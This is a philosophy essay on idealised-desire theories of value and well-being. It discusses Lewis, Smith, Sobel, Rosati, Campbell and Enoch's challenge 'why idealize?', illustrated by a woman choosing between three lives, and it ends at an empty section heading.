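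For Lewis, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Ingrid would have to imagine as thoroughly as she could what a life full of close friendship would be like, and then see whether she wanted to want it. As Sobel describes Lewis's defence of this condition, people who are unsure whether something is good for them often try to imagine it more fully, and they assume that doing so improves their judgement. Lewis's theory extends this practice as far as it will go, so he can answer the charge that the condition is arbitrary.

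Lewis's definition determines which things are values, but not how much each one matters. Ingrid's three goals would probably all pass, and ranking them would require comparing how strongly she desired to desire each one. Lewis doesn't seem to have expected a complete ranking. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, finds him sympathetic to the idea that some moral considerations are incommensurable. Lewis thought there might be dilemmas in which a single virtue makes conflicting demands, and that even an omnipotent being would face conflicts of value that prevented it from being perfectly good. This fits awkwardly with his theory of rational choice, on which agents maximise expected value and so seem to need a single scale. Nolan sets the dilemmas aside and concentrates on cases with a unique, determinate ranking to study how Lewis's ethics fits with his theory of rationality.

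What counts as a value in Lewis's theory depends on who "we" refers to. If it refers to all human beings, a thing that only some people would be disposed to value is not a value. If it refers to the speaker and anyone with similar dispositions, there will be more values, but people who argue may not contradict each other, which is the result Firth wanted to avoid. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this nonconvergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories.

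Even complete agreement among human beings would leave a worry, because all of us might have been disposed differently. Lewis remarks that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else. He can tie the definition of value to the dispositions we actually have, so that neither would be valuable even in a world where everyone adored them. But he did not think this removed the worry. In the reprint, he says that the theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

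Lewis gives a reason for his idealisation and accepts, despite the discomfort, that its results are contingent. If a genuine value could not depend on us in this way, then strictly speaking there may be no values, but loosely speaking, we can call whatever comes closest a value. He thinks the choice between announcing that there are no values and carrying on as before is mainly a matter of temperament.

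### Why second-order desires should win

Suppose again that Ingrid longs for the mountains but wishes she longed for her friends. Lewis sides with the wish. This looks sensible in the case of the addict, whose craving seems foreign to him and whose wish to be rid of it seems his own, but wishes about desires can be foreign too. Ingrid's parents may have taught her that people who like solitude are selfish, and she may have come to resent the lesson. She would then have a third-order desire not to wish that she longed for her friends, and this desire counts in favour of the mountains.

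In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith asks why valuing should be a second-order desire and not a first-order or third-order one. Watson had raised a similar difficulty in the 1970s. A higher-order desire is still a desire, and its level doesn't obviously give it more authority. In Sobel's summary, Smith's complaint is that Humeans have no reason to appeal to second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger.

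Lewis could reply that he counts only the second-order desires that would survive full imaginative acquaintance. That helps with the lesson from Ingrid's parents if the lesson depends on a false picture of solitary people. But first-order desires can be tested in the same way. If Ingrid's longing for the mountains survives the fullest acquaintance with them, it has passed the test that is supposed to give her second-order wish its authority. I think giving second-order desires this special authority is the least well-motivated choice in Lewis's theory, though Enoch would later demand a reason for idealising at all.

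### Smith on justification and agreement

Smith had already explained what he thought was wrong with a merely contingent basis for morality in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared. His contribution is partly a reply to the English philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot had observed that during the German siege of Leningrad, the citizens did not panic at the thought that only their contingent devotion to the city stood between them and the enemy. She asked why moral people shouldn't be like volunteers who happen to love justice and liberty.

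Smith replies that the two kinds of devotion differ. The citizens could have explained why they loved the features of Leningrad and not those of Berlin just by saying that they grew up in Leningrad. It would be absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. They might dislike Berliners, but a person can dislike someone without thinking that he has made a mistake. Smith dislikes people who constantly grin, and he would happily get rid of this dislike if he had a method and a motive. If caring about justice had no better basis, disapproving of a selfish person would be like disapproving of a Berliner. Smith concludes that people who care about justice take themselves to have a justification that would appeal to any rational creature.

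This gives him a narrow definition of arbitrariness, on which an attitude is arbitrary if people can explain it by citing when, where and how they grew up, but cannot justify it. A contingent attitude need not be arbitrary. In a footnote, Smith and colleagues point out that caring about justice might be rationally required even though it is contingent that a given person is rational, and hence that she cares.

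Smith does not think that a person can escape arbitrariness by judging other possible worlds from her own. Someone who cares about justice may dislike the person she would be in a world where she cared only for herself, but in that world she dislikes the self who cares about justice. This seems to me to count equally against defining value by our actual dispositions, since people with other dispositions could define it by theirs.

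Ingrid's love of her mountains is very much like loving Leningrad. If her ranking concerns only her own life, she can probably admit that it is arbitrary in Smith's sense without panicking. But in *The Moral Problem*, Smith made a more ambitious claim about all reasons for action, which would include her reasons for choosing a job. The argument has five steps:

1. A person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she would want herself to do it in those circumstances if she were fully rational.
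2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.
3. When people say that there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances, they do not mean that there is a reason relative to their own starting desires. If two of them disagree about it, at least one is mistaken.
4. There are therefore reasons only if all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances.
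5. Correct deliberation could produce this agreement, and there is some evidence that it would.

Smith starts with an advice model, then builds on Williams by adding a form of deliberation that he calls systematic justification, which resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium. A person looks for a set of desires that is more coherent and unified than the one she has. If Ingrid wants to visit one friend in hospital, help another move house and write to a third, she may find that a general desire to be loyal makes sense of all three. She could then come to want loyalty for its own sake, and stop wanting to drop a fourth friend who has become dull. If this is a rational improvement, reasoning can change a person's terminal goals in a way that Hume did not allow.

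The third step is more plausible for morality than for other subjects. Smith's contribution to the symposium contrasts moral disagreement with disagreement over whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter. Most people will attribute the disagreement about painters to taste, but they resist doing so when the question is how much justice matters compared with self-interest. Ingrid's question about her own life seems closer to the one about painters.

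Smith can partly accommodate this. He treats a preference for wine or beer as part of a person's circumstances. A wine drinker and a beer drinker may therefore have reasons to go to different bars, and all fully rational people could still agree that anyone who prefers wine should go to the wine bar. They could also agree that anyone with Ingrid's attachments should stay near their friends, while her cousin should move to the coast. But it is hard to decide which desires count as circumstances. If all of them do, the agreement is compatible with almost any difference between people's goals. If none do, everyone has to rank friendship, knowledge and wilderness in the same order, which is hard to believe.

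### Coherent desires that never meet

The fifth step has attracted the most criticism. Smith supports it by arguing that moral argument tends to produce agreement, citing the long debates over slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. Argument may have caused some of those changes, but others may have come from war, economic change or the gradual exclusion of people who disagreed, and the examples don't separate these causes. Many of the participants also already shared a good deal, including the belief that other people's suffering matters.

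Sobel argued in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had not shown why fully rational agents would end up with the same desires. Others, including Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, raised similar objections. The basic problem is that coherence is a relation among one person's desires. Suppose Ingrid wants to protect a forest, walk alone and keep a river clean, and unifies these desires under a general concern for wild nature. Her cousin wants to repair old boats, train apprentices and keep the harbour working, and unifies these under a concern for craft. Each woman's desires are now more coherent, but the two sets are no more alike, and neither woman has made a mistake that more coherence would expose.

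A version of the same problem arises for beliefs, since two internally consistent accounts of the world can contradict each other. But people with different beliefs keep receiving evidence from the same world, which tends to make their beliefs converge. Desires would have a similar common input if people could perceive values that exist independently of them. Smith can't appeal to such values, because his theory explains reasons in terms of what rational people would want.

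In reply, Smith distinguishes the claim that talk of reasons presupposes agreement from the claim that agreement would occur. He says that only the first is a claim about the concept of a reason. The second could turn out to be false, in which case there would be no reasons. He thinks the only way to find out is to give the arguments and see whom they convince. He also considers a successful criminal who thinks he has a reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. Almost everyone else disagrees, and Smith regards the criminal as intellectually arrogant for sticking to his opinion without a good answer to them.

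The charge of arrogance works only if the criminal accepts that he and his critics are asking the same question. He could say that they are right about what *they* would want after full reflection, but that he was talking only about himself. Smith would reply that the criminal is then not talking about reasons. Smith may be right about the word "reasons", but the criminal can stop using it without changing his plans. James Lenman raised a related objection to Smith using the Daleks, the merciless aliens of *Doctor Who*, and later writers have invented many other coherent agents with terrible goals.

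In papers of the early 2010s Smith relied less on coherence. He argued that any ideal agent must have certain desires because it is an agent. Above all, it must desire to help others exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere when they do. Agents who shared these desires would agree about part of morality, whatever other desires they started with. But Ingrid could take any of her three jobs without interfering with anyone, and the desire to help seems to leave the choice largely open.

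## Whether one advisor can compare every possible life, 1988 to 2012

Smith's arguments leave Ingrid's choice open, so the answer would have to come from what she would want once she knew what each option was like. Her advisor has to know a life devoted to research, a life among friends and a life in the reserve well enough to compare them fairly. Between 1988 and 1995 the philosophers David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published the four main sceptical papers on whether anyone could do this. Some of their objections depend on the limits of human memory, patience or sanity, and a theorist could meet these by imagining a more powerful mind, but others would apply to any mind making the comparison.

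### The same facts in different forms

The first target was Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) explains that Brandt counts an effect on a desire only if it comes from the content of the information.

Velleman objected that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on her desires. Ingrid could learn from a line in the contract, a film, or the last warden's diary that the warden spends five months of the year alone. The film might make her want the job more, and the diary might put her off it. Brandt's restriction doesn't settle which she should use, because information always comes in some form. Brandt also can't tell her to use whichever form best conveys how much the solitude matters, since she was supposed to use the procedure to find out how much it matters.

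A defender could say that the film and the diary convey different facts, so a fully informed Ingrid would have taken in both. That reduces the problem, but the facts still don't determine how much attention she should give each one.

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) raises the related worry that vivid information can disturb people without improving their judgement. Suppose Ingrid could not eat dinner with her friends without picturing in detail what was happening in everybody's stomach. She might come to prefer eating alone. Her picture would be accurate and its content would have changed her preference, so the change would pass Brandt's test. But hardly anyone would conclude that dinner with friends had been bad for her all along.

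Railton's advice model helps with this case because an advisor disgusted by digestion would know that the actual Ingrid rarely thinks about it, and could still want her to go to the dinner. The model is less helpful if the information has changed what the advisor cares about, for example if a constant, vivid awareness of death has made all friendships seem pointless. A theorist could give the advisor a steadier temperament, but would then have to decide which reactions are disturbances and which are insights, and that decision could favour some goals over others. Giving the advisor more intelligence or a better memory would not remove the need for that decision.

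### Hearing about a life and living it

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full information approach "unworkable", and much of his case concerns how an advisor could learn what a life is like. The advisor could hear reports of the life or have its experiences, and having the experiences would seem to represent the life most faithfully.

A simpler method is for Ingrid's advisor to read everything that researchers, wardens and loyal friends have written about their lives. But Sobel holds that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. A person who has never been in love can learn that lovers sleep badly and still not grasp why they think love is worth it. This premise is open to dispute, because people judge many lives they have never led, and nobody needs to starve to know that starving is bad. But Ingrid's comparison is finer,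 because she is choosing between three lives that people find worthwhile, and someone who only reads about them could easily misjudge how worthwhile each one is.

Alternatively, the advisor could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but those memories would change some experiences and rule out others. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which depends partly on never having kissed anyone before, so an advisor who remembers many earlier lives cannot have that experience. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds that if every life included 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect only the first time. In the same way, a first winter alone in the reserve would feel different to someone who remembered forty years among friends. A better memory would make this problem worse, so the problem isn't due to the practical limits of human minds.

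In Sobel's last version, the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who wrote under the name crazy88, distinguished two objections that Sobel makes to this amnesia model. The first is that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The reserve may have seemed the most important thing in the world to Ingrid's advisor as a warden, and a laboratory may have seemed just as important to the advisor as a researcher. Once the memories return, the advisor looks back on both lives from a standpoint that neither the warden nor the researcher had, and there is no obvious reason to trust that standpoint over theirs.

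The second objection is that the process might drive the advisor insane. A theorist could require the advisor to stay sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good might go insane, and then no suitable advisor would exist.

Campbell thinks the amnesia model can work if the advisor judges only which life feels better from the inside, not which life she wants for the actual person. She can relive any life as often as she likes, with no memory of the others while she is in it, and afterwards she recalls it as someone recalls a vivid dream. She compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points for a win, one if she can't tell the difference, and none for a loss.

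The points can give a ranking even when some comparisons are too close to call. Suppose she can't tell X from Y, or Y from Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1.

This method assumes that when the advisor can't tell which of two lives is better, they are nearly equal. Campbell defends the assumption with an example. Someone may be unsure whether an hour of playing catch with a son was more satisfying than a good Thai meal, but if the meal gets steadily worse, with a hair in the food and then a rude waiter, they will eventually judge the game more satisfying. The example shows that the uncertainty has limits, but not that the two experiences were close to begin with.

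The scores can depend on which other lives are in the comparison. Suppose the advisor cannot rank the research post against the warden's job, even when one of them is made slightly worse. Adding a slightly worse research post to the list gives the original post 3 points and the warden's job 2. Adding a slightly worse warden's job instead reverses the scores. These two results could not both occur if every life had a place on a single scale of satisfaction and the advisor was equally sensitive all along it, so Campbell's ranking depends on there being such a scale.

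Even if Campbell's account succeeds, it wouldn't rank Ingrid's goals, because it covers only how good a life feels. He allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer. Ingrid values knowledge for its own sake, and might want it even if another life would feel better.

### One person, several advisors

Sobel also argues that Ingrid has many advisors, not the single one assumed so far. What a person cares about changes over her life, so an idealised version of Ingrid at thirty may give different advice from an idealised version of her at sixty. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this the "too many voices" objection and consider three responses. Choosing the advisor from one moment in her life would be arbitrary. Combining the advice of all the advisors requires a rule for weighing one's preferences against another's. The claim that they would all agree needs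 an argument.

The problem arises even at a single moment. Campbell quotes Velleman's point that nobody can know everything, so a person would have to change a great deal to become fully informed, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick." One alteration might give Ingrid more patience for detail, while another might give her a stronger imagination. If the resulting advisors disagreed, there would be no fact about what a fully informed Ingrid would want.

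Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish idealised agents from extrapolated ones. An idealised agent is one who has certain features, such as complete knowledge, however she came by them. An extrapolated agent is the result of putting the original person through a particular process. Specifying the process in enough detail would remove Velleman's indeterminacy, but someone would have to choose the process.

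Campbell argues that his advisors would agree because they only report how satisfying each life was. If a life felt good to the person living it, that is a fact, and any advisor who later denies it has misremembered. He concedes that without such a fact, he would know of no adequate solution to the problem of too many voices. Railton and Lewis therefore cannot use his answer, because they wanted the advisor's attitudes to determine what was good, not just report it.

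Muehlhauser and Williamson instead propose a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. They were defending coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an artificial intelligence that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. To find out what Ingrid would want, they would simulate many versions of her, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would sit in the parliament, vote on the options and trade support with one another. No version would have to live more than one life, so the objections to amnesia wouldn't apply.

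They admit that this has drawbacks. No member of the parliament would have experienced all the other lives, so members might overvalue or undervalue parts of their own. If most of the possible lives would drive Ingrid mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad. The simulated people might also have moral claims on whoever created them. And a different choice of members or voting rules could change the outcome, so the parliament reduces the number of voices but adds choices that need their own defence.

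Muehlhauser and Williamson think such imperfections are acceptable because they use the advisors only as evidence of what is good for a person. They say that a theory defining a person's good has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, while a method for finding it out only has to be reasonably accurate. This defence is fair, but only if something other than the parliament's verdict makes one life better for Ingrid than another. An idealising subjectivist who says that the verdict itself makes one life better cannot use it.

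A better reply for the subjectivist is that the theory need not give an unambiguous answer in every case. A definition of a heap that gave an exact number of grains would be suspect, because heaps have no exact boundary. Similarly, a theory of value does not need to be more precise than its subject. If some of Ingrid's advisors put knowledge first and others put wilderness first, perhaps neither matters more. The theory could keep only the comparisons on which all her advisors agree.

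As with Firth's observers, this leaves a partial ranking, which may not help Ingrid choose a job. The reply also depends on there being competent advisors to consult, which Rosati denies in her main objection.

### An advisor without a point of view

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the ordinary thought that people could evaluate their options if they knew enough about all of them at once. She objects that someone who knew that much might no longer have a point of view from which to choose.

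Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains the argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavour. A person who chooses liquorice over peach still has the same tastes afterwards. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which capacities to develop and which to suppress. A normal person has to be sympathetic already to appreciate the first life fully, and fairly insensitive to appreciate the second. To appreciate both, an advisor would have to change character so completely from one to the other that no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

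Ingrid's options are less extreme, but the same thing could happen. A good warden might need to enjoy silence so much that company becomes a burden, and a good friend might need to find long silences hard to bear. An advisor with the warden's temperament would favour the reserve, and one with the friend's would favour the town. It is unclear which temperament the comparison should be based on if the advisor has both in turn, or what it could be based on if the advisor has neither.

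Norlin replies that Rosati shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficult problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible. That seems right as a matter of logic. People sometimes appreciate a way of life they have given up, and a novelist can write convincingly about characters with incompatible temperaments. An advisor with a much better memory and imagination might be able to understand every life without being taken over by any of them.

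But even an advisor with unlimited mental capacity, who knew exactly how much the warden loves the mountains and how much the friend loves company, would need preferences to choose between the two lives. Those preferences could come from the actual Ingrid, but she hasn't settled the question herself. If they come from somewhere else, a defender of the theory has to explain where.

Shemmer thinks Sobel and Rosati's argument succeeds against Railton's view in its usual form. As he states it, a fully informed advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, but experiencing an event from one rules out experiencing it from the other. He believes his fourth reading of Railton avoids the objection, but doesn't argue for this.

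### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati also argues that even if a suitable advisor exists, the actual person might have no reason to accept the advice. A person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not share her advisor's concerns or care what her advisor wants.

Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, an empathetic advisor's wishes may not move her. She could say that the advisor isn't really her and that its wishes give her no reason to obey, just as the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self give someone who hates chocolate no reason to order a chocolate pie.

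Rosati doesn't think the advisor has to be the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports, she allows that the advisor's reactions could have authority if the advisor's standpoint answered the concerns that made the person look for a better view of her life. That condition seems easiest to meet for someone like Ingrid, who seeks advice to learn what her options are like. A person who has no doubts about her life may have no such concerns. Rosati also worries that the changes needed to make someone fully informed might give her character traits that make her unfit to advise anyone.

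Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information accounts against Rosati's objection that they can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Rosati had argued that these accounts identify someone with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivational system. If Ingrid is impatient with her friends but wants to be more patient, that wish is among the attitudes her advisor starts from.

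This is a good answer to the charge that the account ignores her ideals, but it doesn't settle how much weight an ideal should have when it conflicts with her other motives. Lewis faced the same difficulty with second-order desires.

Beaulieu also argues that full information would change someone's motives for the better, so these changes don't undermine the advisor's authority. Some changes surely would be beneficial. If Ingrid stopped wanting the research post because she learned that the laboratory was about to close, she would have no complaint. But a defender of the account can't call a change beneficial just because a fully informed person would approve of it, since Rosati questions that person's authority. If Beaulieu means beneficial by the actual person's own standards, his argument isn't circular, but some changes may then not count as beneficial. For example, the woman who criticises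 her friends might regard empathy as a weakness.

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor used to perfect knowledge and vast experience might decide that the actual person's life was so limited that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how a person might regard her own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She might judge it harshly because of what she had lost, even if it was fairly good in absolute terms. They concede that the parliament probably doesn't solve this problem.

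A theorist could forbid the advisor to compare the actual person's life with the advisor's own. That would be reasonable if the comparison biases the advisor, but calling it a bias assumes that the person's limited life is better than the advisor thinks. The objection doesn't depend on any particular weakness of human minds. If anything, the advisor's contempt seems more likely to grow as the two minds differ more.

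### Advisors unlike human minds

Many of the worries about madness, memory and time assume that the advisor has something like a human brain. A defender can reply that an ideal advisor needn't have one. A mind that could hold a million lives in memory without confusion might also do so without distress. Physics doesn't seem to rule out such a mind, even if no human could have one.

This reply is convincing about practical limits. It may also help with the case of the first kiss, since a sufficiently powerful mind might work out exactly how a first kiss would affect an inexperienced person without ever having been kissed. Whether that mind would also know what the kiss was *like* depends on whether experience provides information that nothing else can.

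But more intelligence doesn't help the advisor if the standard for comparing lives changes with the choice. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer being single if she married and being married if she stayed single. An advisor could predict both preferences perfectly and still not know which one determines what is better for her. Ingrid may be in the opposite position, where she would be glad of whichever life she chose. As a warden she would rank wilderness first, as a researcher she would rank knowledge first, and neither ranking would be a mistake.

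Making the advisor less human also weakens the reason for caring what the advisor wants. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says that these theories combine the intuition that a person's good depends on her own motives with the epistemic intuition that it should not depend on her ignorance. He finds the first very attractive because it explains why people take an interest in their own good. Someone who rejected it could instead explain that interest by supposing that everyone has a general desire for their own good, whatever it turns out to be. Loeb replies that it is unclear why anyone would have such a desire if her good might have nothing to do with her motives.

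Loeb's objections to full information are more empirical than Sobel's. Learning enough about even a few lives might take several lifetimes, and a person's judgements could keep changing as she learned more. Brandt avoided part of this problem by using only the science of the person's own day, but Loeb thought this made a person's good depend too much on when she lived. If a food poisoned people in 1700, it was bad for them even though no scientist knew why. Without Brandt's restriction, the person again needs complete information, and Loeb argued that the laws of human psychology prevent anyone from having it.

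A defender can say that those laws only describe how human beings happen to be, and that a theory may refer to a different kind of being. But Loeb's first intuition concerned the person's own motives, and a being with none of Ingrid's limits might share few of her motives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations a full information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Ingrid's friendships matter to her partly because she has time for only a few, and a being with unlimited time might not value them in the same way.

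A more modest theory would remove fewer of her limits. Norlin suggests that full information could mean everything a person is capable of knowing about her options, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Ingrid's advisor would then be someone recognisably like her who had visited the reserve, talked to the researchers, spent a few weeks alone and thought about it calmly. The advisor would not have to live every possible life, and would still have motives close to Ingrid's.

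The modest version avoids most of the objections to full information, including those about amnesia, madness and contempt for ordinary lives. But it doesn't ensure that several such advisors would agree, and it needs a principle for how much information is enough. If enough means whatever Ingrid could learn before she has to choose, an unlucky deadline could affect what is good for her, but if it means whatever she could learn in a lifetime, the advisor may have to be someone she has not yet become.

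## Why idealise at all: Enoch's challenge and the replies, 2005 to 2025

Even the modest advisor is better placed than Ingrid, and most objections to full information concern how much better placed an advisor can be. David Enoch, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asked the more basic question of why anyone should improve Ingrid's attitudes before consulting them, if those attitudes are what make things good for her.

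### A watch that is always right

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) compares idealisation to looking after a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's batteries and have it cleaned, because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. But this is a reason only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time did depend on the watch's reading, a neglected watch would be as good as a new one, because whatever the reading, "that this is the reading would make it right".

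A realist, who believes that some goals matter more than others whatever anyone thinks, can treat Ingrid like the first watch. An idealising subjectivist can't, because on that view her attitudes ground the ranking, so there is no independent ranking for a better-informed Ingrid to detect more reliably. It is then unclear why her preference after a month in the reserve should override the one she has this morning.

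Sobel mentions earlier critics who made similar complaints, including Arthur Ripstein and Elijah Millgram, but says that Enoch drew the strongest conclusion. Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to move away from a person's actual desires, let alone to prefer one idealisation to another. His argument leaves them with a dilemma. They can explain why actual desires should count, but a theory based on those desires gives hopeless results. Idealised desires give better results, but subjectivists can't explain why they should count without giving up subjectivism.

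The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) describes how one of the hopeless results arises in morality. If an act is wrong for a person whenever she disapproves of it, she can never be mistaken about what is wrong for her. She also can't make moral progress and has no reason to reflect. Ingrid's question would be just as pointless if her present ranking were correct simply because she holds it.

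### Other reasons to idealise

Enoch considers three other reasons a subjectivist might give. One is that idealised theories agree with people's considered verdicts. He grants for the sake of argument that they agree perfectly, but points out that philosophers could in principle construct many theories that do so. A theory therefore needs something else in its favour. Agreement with verdicts also wouldn't help Ingrid much. Most people are sure that petrol is bad for Williams's drinker, but nobody is sure whether friendship matters more for Ingrid than wilderness, so there is no verdict on her case for a theory to match.

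A subjectivist could also repeat Lewis's point that people already idealise when they are unsure about an option. Enoch accepts this but thinks it supports his own view. He believes ordinary people are unreflective realists, who imagine the option more fully because they assume it is already good or bad and want to find out which. The assumption may be false, but it still best explains what they do.

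Finally, a subjectivist could admit that ordinary thought about value is confused and propose to revise it. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage theories of this kind. Sobel points out that this is a large exemption, since Brandt, Williams, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in that spirit.

A revisionary theorist still has to explain why someone who stops believing in independent values should go on gathering information about the options. That person needs a new reason, just as a villager who stops believing that a spring cures illness needs a new reason to go on drinking from it, such as liking the taste.

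A property can depend on people's responses without depending on all of them. Even if being red is just a matter of looking red to people, it makes sense to count only how a tomato looks in daylight, not under a blue lamp. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that grounding and idealisation are incompatible, but it does less to justify a particular idealisation. Daylight is a sensible standard for colour because people spend much of their time in it and mostly agree about what they see. Nobody has ever been fully informed, and philosophers dispute whether fully informed people would agree. Slight differences in daylight also rarely matter, while a slight difference between two idealisations could decide which job is best for Ingrid.

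A bolder subjectivist would deny that ordinary thought is realist. Perhaps people assume only that they can be wrong about what is good for them. A subjectivist can allow for that, since what Ingrid wants now may differ from what she would want with better information.

But realists usually appeal to more than the possibility of error. According to Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, realists such as Thomas Nagel rely on the experience of values as having their own authority, which people ought to live up to. Reitsma criticises Marko Jurjako, who bases reasons for action on the desires of idealised agents. Reitsma thinks realists have good grounds for saying that Jurjako fails to address the intuitions that best support their view. He also argues that Jurjako doesn't need idealised agents, because a simpler subjectivism can solve the problem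 that led him to use them.

### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising. His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the lingering taste of toothpaste spoils whichever comes first. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it towards a particular answer. All these precautions have a purpose, and none requires the testers to assume that some flavour is already her favourite.

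The purpose is to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. Sobel thinks full information should do the same for lives. There are facts about what a winter in the reserve would be like for Ingrid, including how it would feel. Because these are not facts about value, a subjectivist can want her to get them right. Her picture of the options should track these facts as Enoch's watch should track the time, but her preference between the options doesn't have to track anything.

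Sobel still has to explain why an accurate picture gives a preference authority. He answers that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart wants a marriage to the man she imagines, and marrying the real one wouldn't give her that. If wanting something makes it good for a person, she has to want the thing itself. Sobel thinks people have this distinction in mind when they say that they didn't "really want" something.

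This argument is better at explaining why some actual desires should not count than why merely possible desires should. The woman's desire is for the wrong thing, but a person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it that more information could correct. Here Sobel relies on the idea that something can suit a person who doesn't yet want it. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once they tried it, it already suits them. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what would please the child.

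That is persuasive about ice cream, but children already want to eat things that taste nice. Sobel records a similar worry from an anonymous referee, that the taster may only be learning which flavour she will enjoy most, when enjoyment is what she wanted all along. In that case the information corrects a mistake about means. Ingrid doesn't value knowledge, friendship and wilderness as means to some further goal, so information can't rank them by showing which one best serves such a goal.

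Sobel also disputes Enoch's claim that actual desires should count by default. Enoch had argued that the intuitions behind subjectivism are about people as they are, such as Railton's that a person's good should engage her and Williams's that her reasons should be capable of explaining what she does. Sobel replies that a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't find the preferences she forms from their answers alien. He adds that people can feel alienated from desires they actually have, as Lewis's addict does, so counting every actual desire is a poor way to connect people with their good. And Williams wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons, which would be impossible if a reason had to motivate the actual person.

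Enoch was not persuaded, and he titled his rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel seems to have partly met the original challenge. His reason for wanting accurate information comes from the subjectivist's own starting point and doesn't depend on already knowing what is good for anyone. However, it supports only improvements that give a person a more accurate picture of her options.

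### Calm, empathy and coherence

Suppose Ingrid has just quarrelled with her closest friend. If her anger makes her forget twenty good years, her picture of the friendship is wrong, and Sobel has a reason to prefer what she would want when calm. But she might remember all of it and, for the moment, care less. Her desire is then based on an accurate picture of the friendship both when she is angry and when she is calm, so Sobel's reason doesn't favour either state.

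Empathy raises a similar difficulty because it involves both understanding other people's feelings and caring about them. If Ingrid leaves, her friends will be lonely, and she doesn't have an accurate picture of leaving until she understands what that will be like for them. Sobel can therefore require that understanding. But two people could understand the loneliness equally well and care about it to different degrees, and he has no reason to give more authority to the one who cares more.

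Sobel can handle Gibbard's dinner example better than Brandt could. Sobel wants Ingrid to know what dinner with her friends would be like *for her*. She wouldn't normally be thinking about what is happening in their stomachs, so an accurate forecast could leave their stomachs out.

His reason for idealising doesn't support requiring preferences to be coherent. Carlsmith's Francene, whose preferences among three cities are cyclical, might know all three well. Each of her preferences would then be for a city as it really is, but together they wouldn't rank the cities. Sobel mentions another argument, on which the function of reason is to discover what is true. Desires formed with complete information are then as responsive to reason as desires can be, and it isn't arbitrary to listen to a more rational version of a person. Someone who thinks cyclical preferences are irrational could extend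 this argument to exclude them.

But Sobel sets the argument aside, because it doesn't seem to be what subjectivists had in mind. Williams asked only for the absence of false beliefs, and Lewis only for an accurate imagination. Sobel also reports an objection from Hallvard Lillehammer, who thinks that rationality is already a normative notion, so a subjectivist who appeals to it hasn't explained everything normative in terms of desires.

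Accurate information can sometimes settle how two goals rank. Ingrid has had friends all her life but knows the reserve mainly from photographs. Her longing for wilderness may be mostly for something she has imagined, and a few weeks at the reserve could weaken it enough to put friendship clearly ahead. Sobel would have good reason to trust that ranking.

Suppose, though, that she enjoys the reserve exactly as much as she hoped. She now has an accurate desire for each goal, and both count under Sobel's reason for idealising. If one desire is steadily stronger, its goal ranks higher. If their relative strength depends on her mood, or on which option she thought about last, his reason doesn't settle when to measure them. The ice-cream testers vary the order because a lingering taste can distort the next flavour. If the order instead changed how much the taster cared about sweetness, neither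 result would be distorted, and the testers might have to conclude that the taster had no favourite.

### Idealisation as part of valuing

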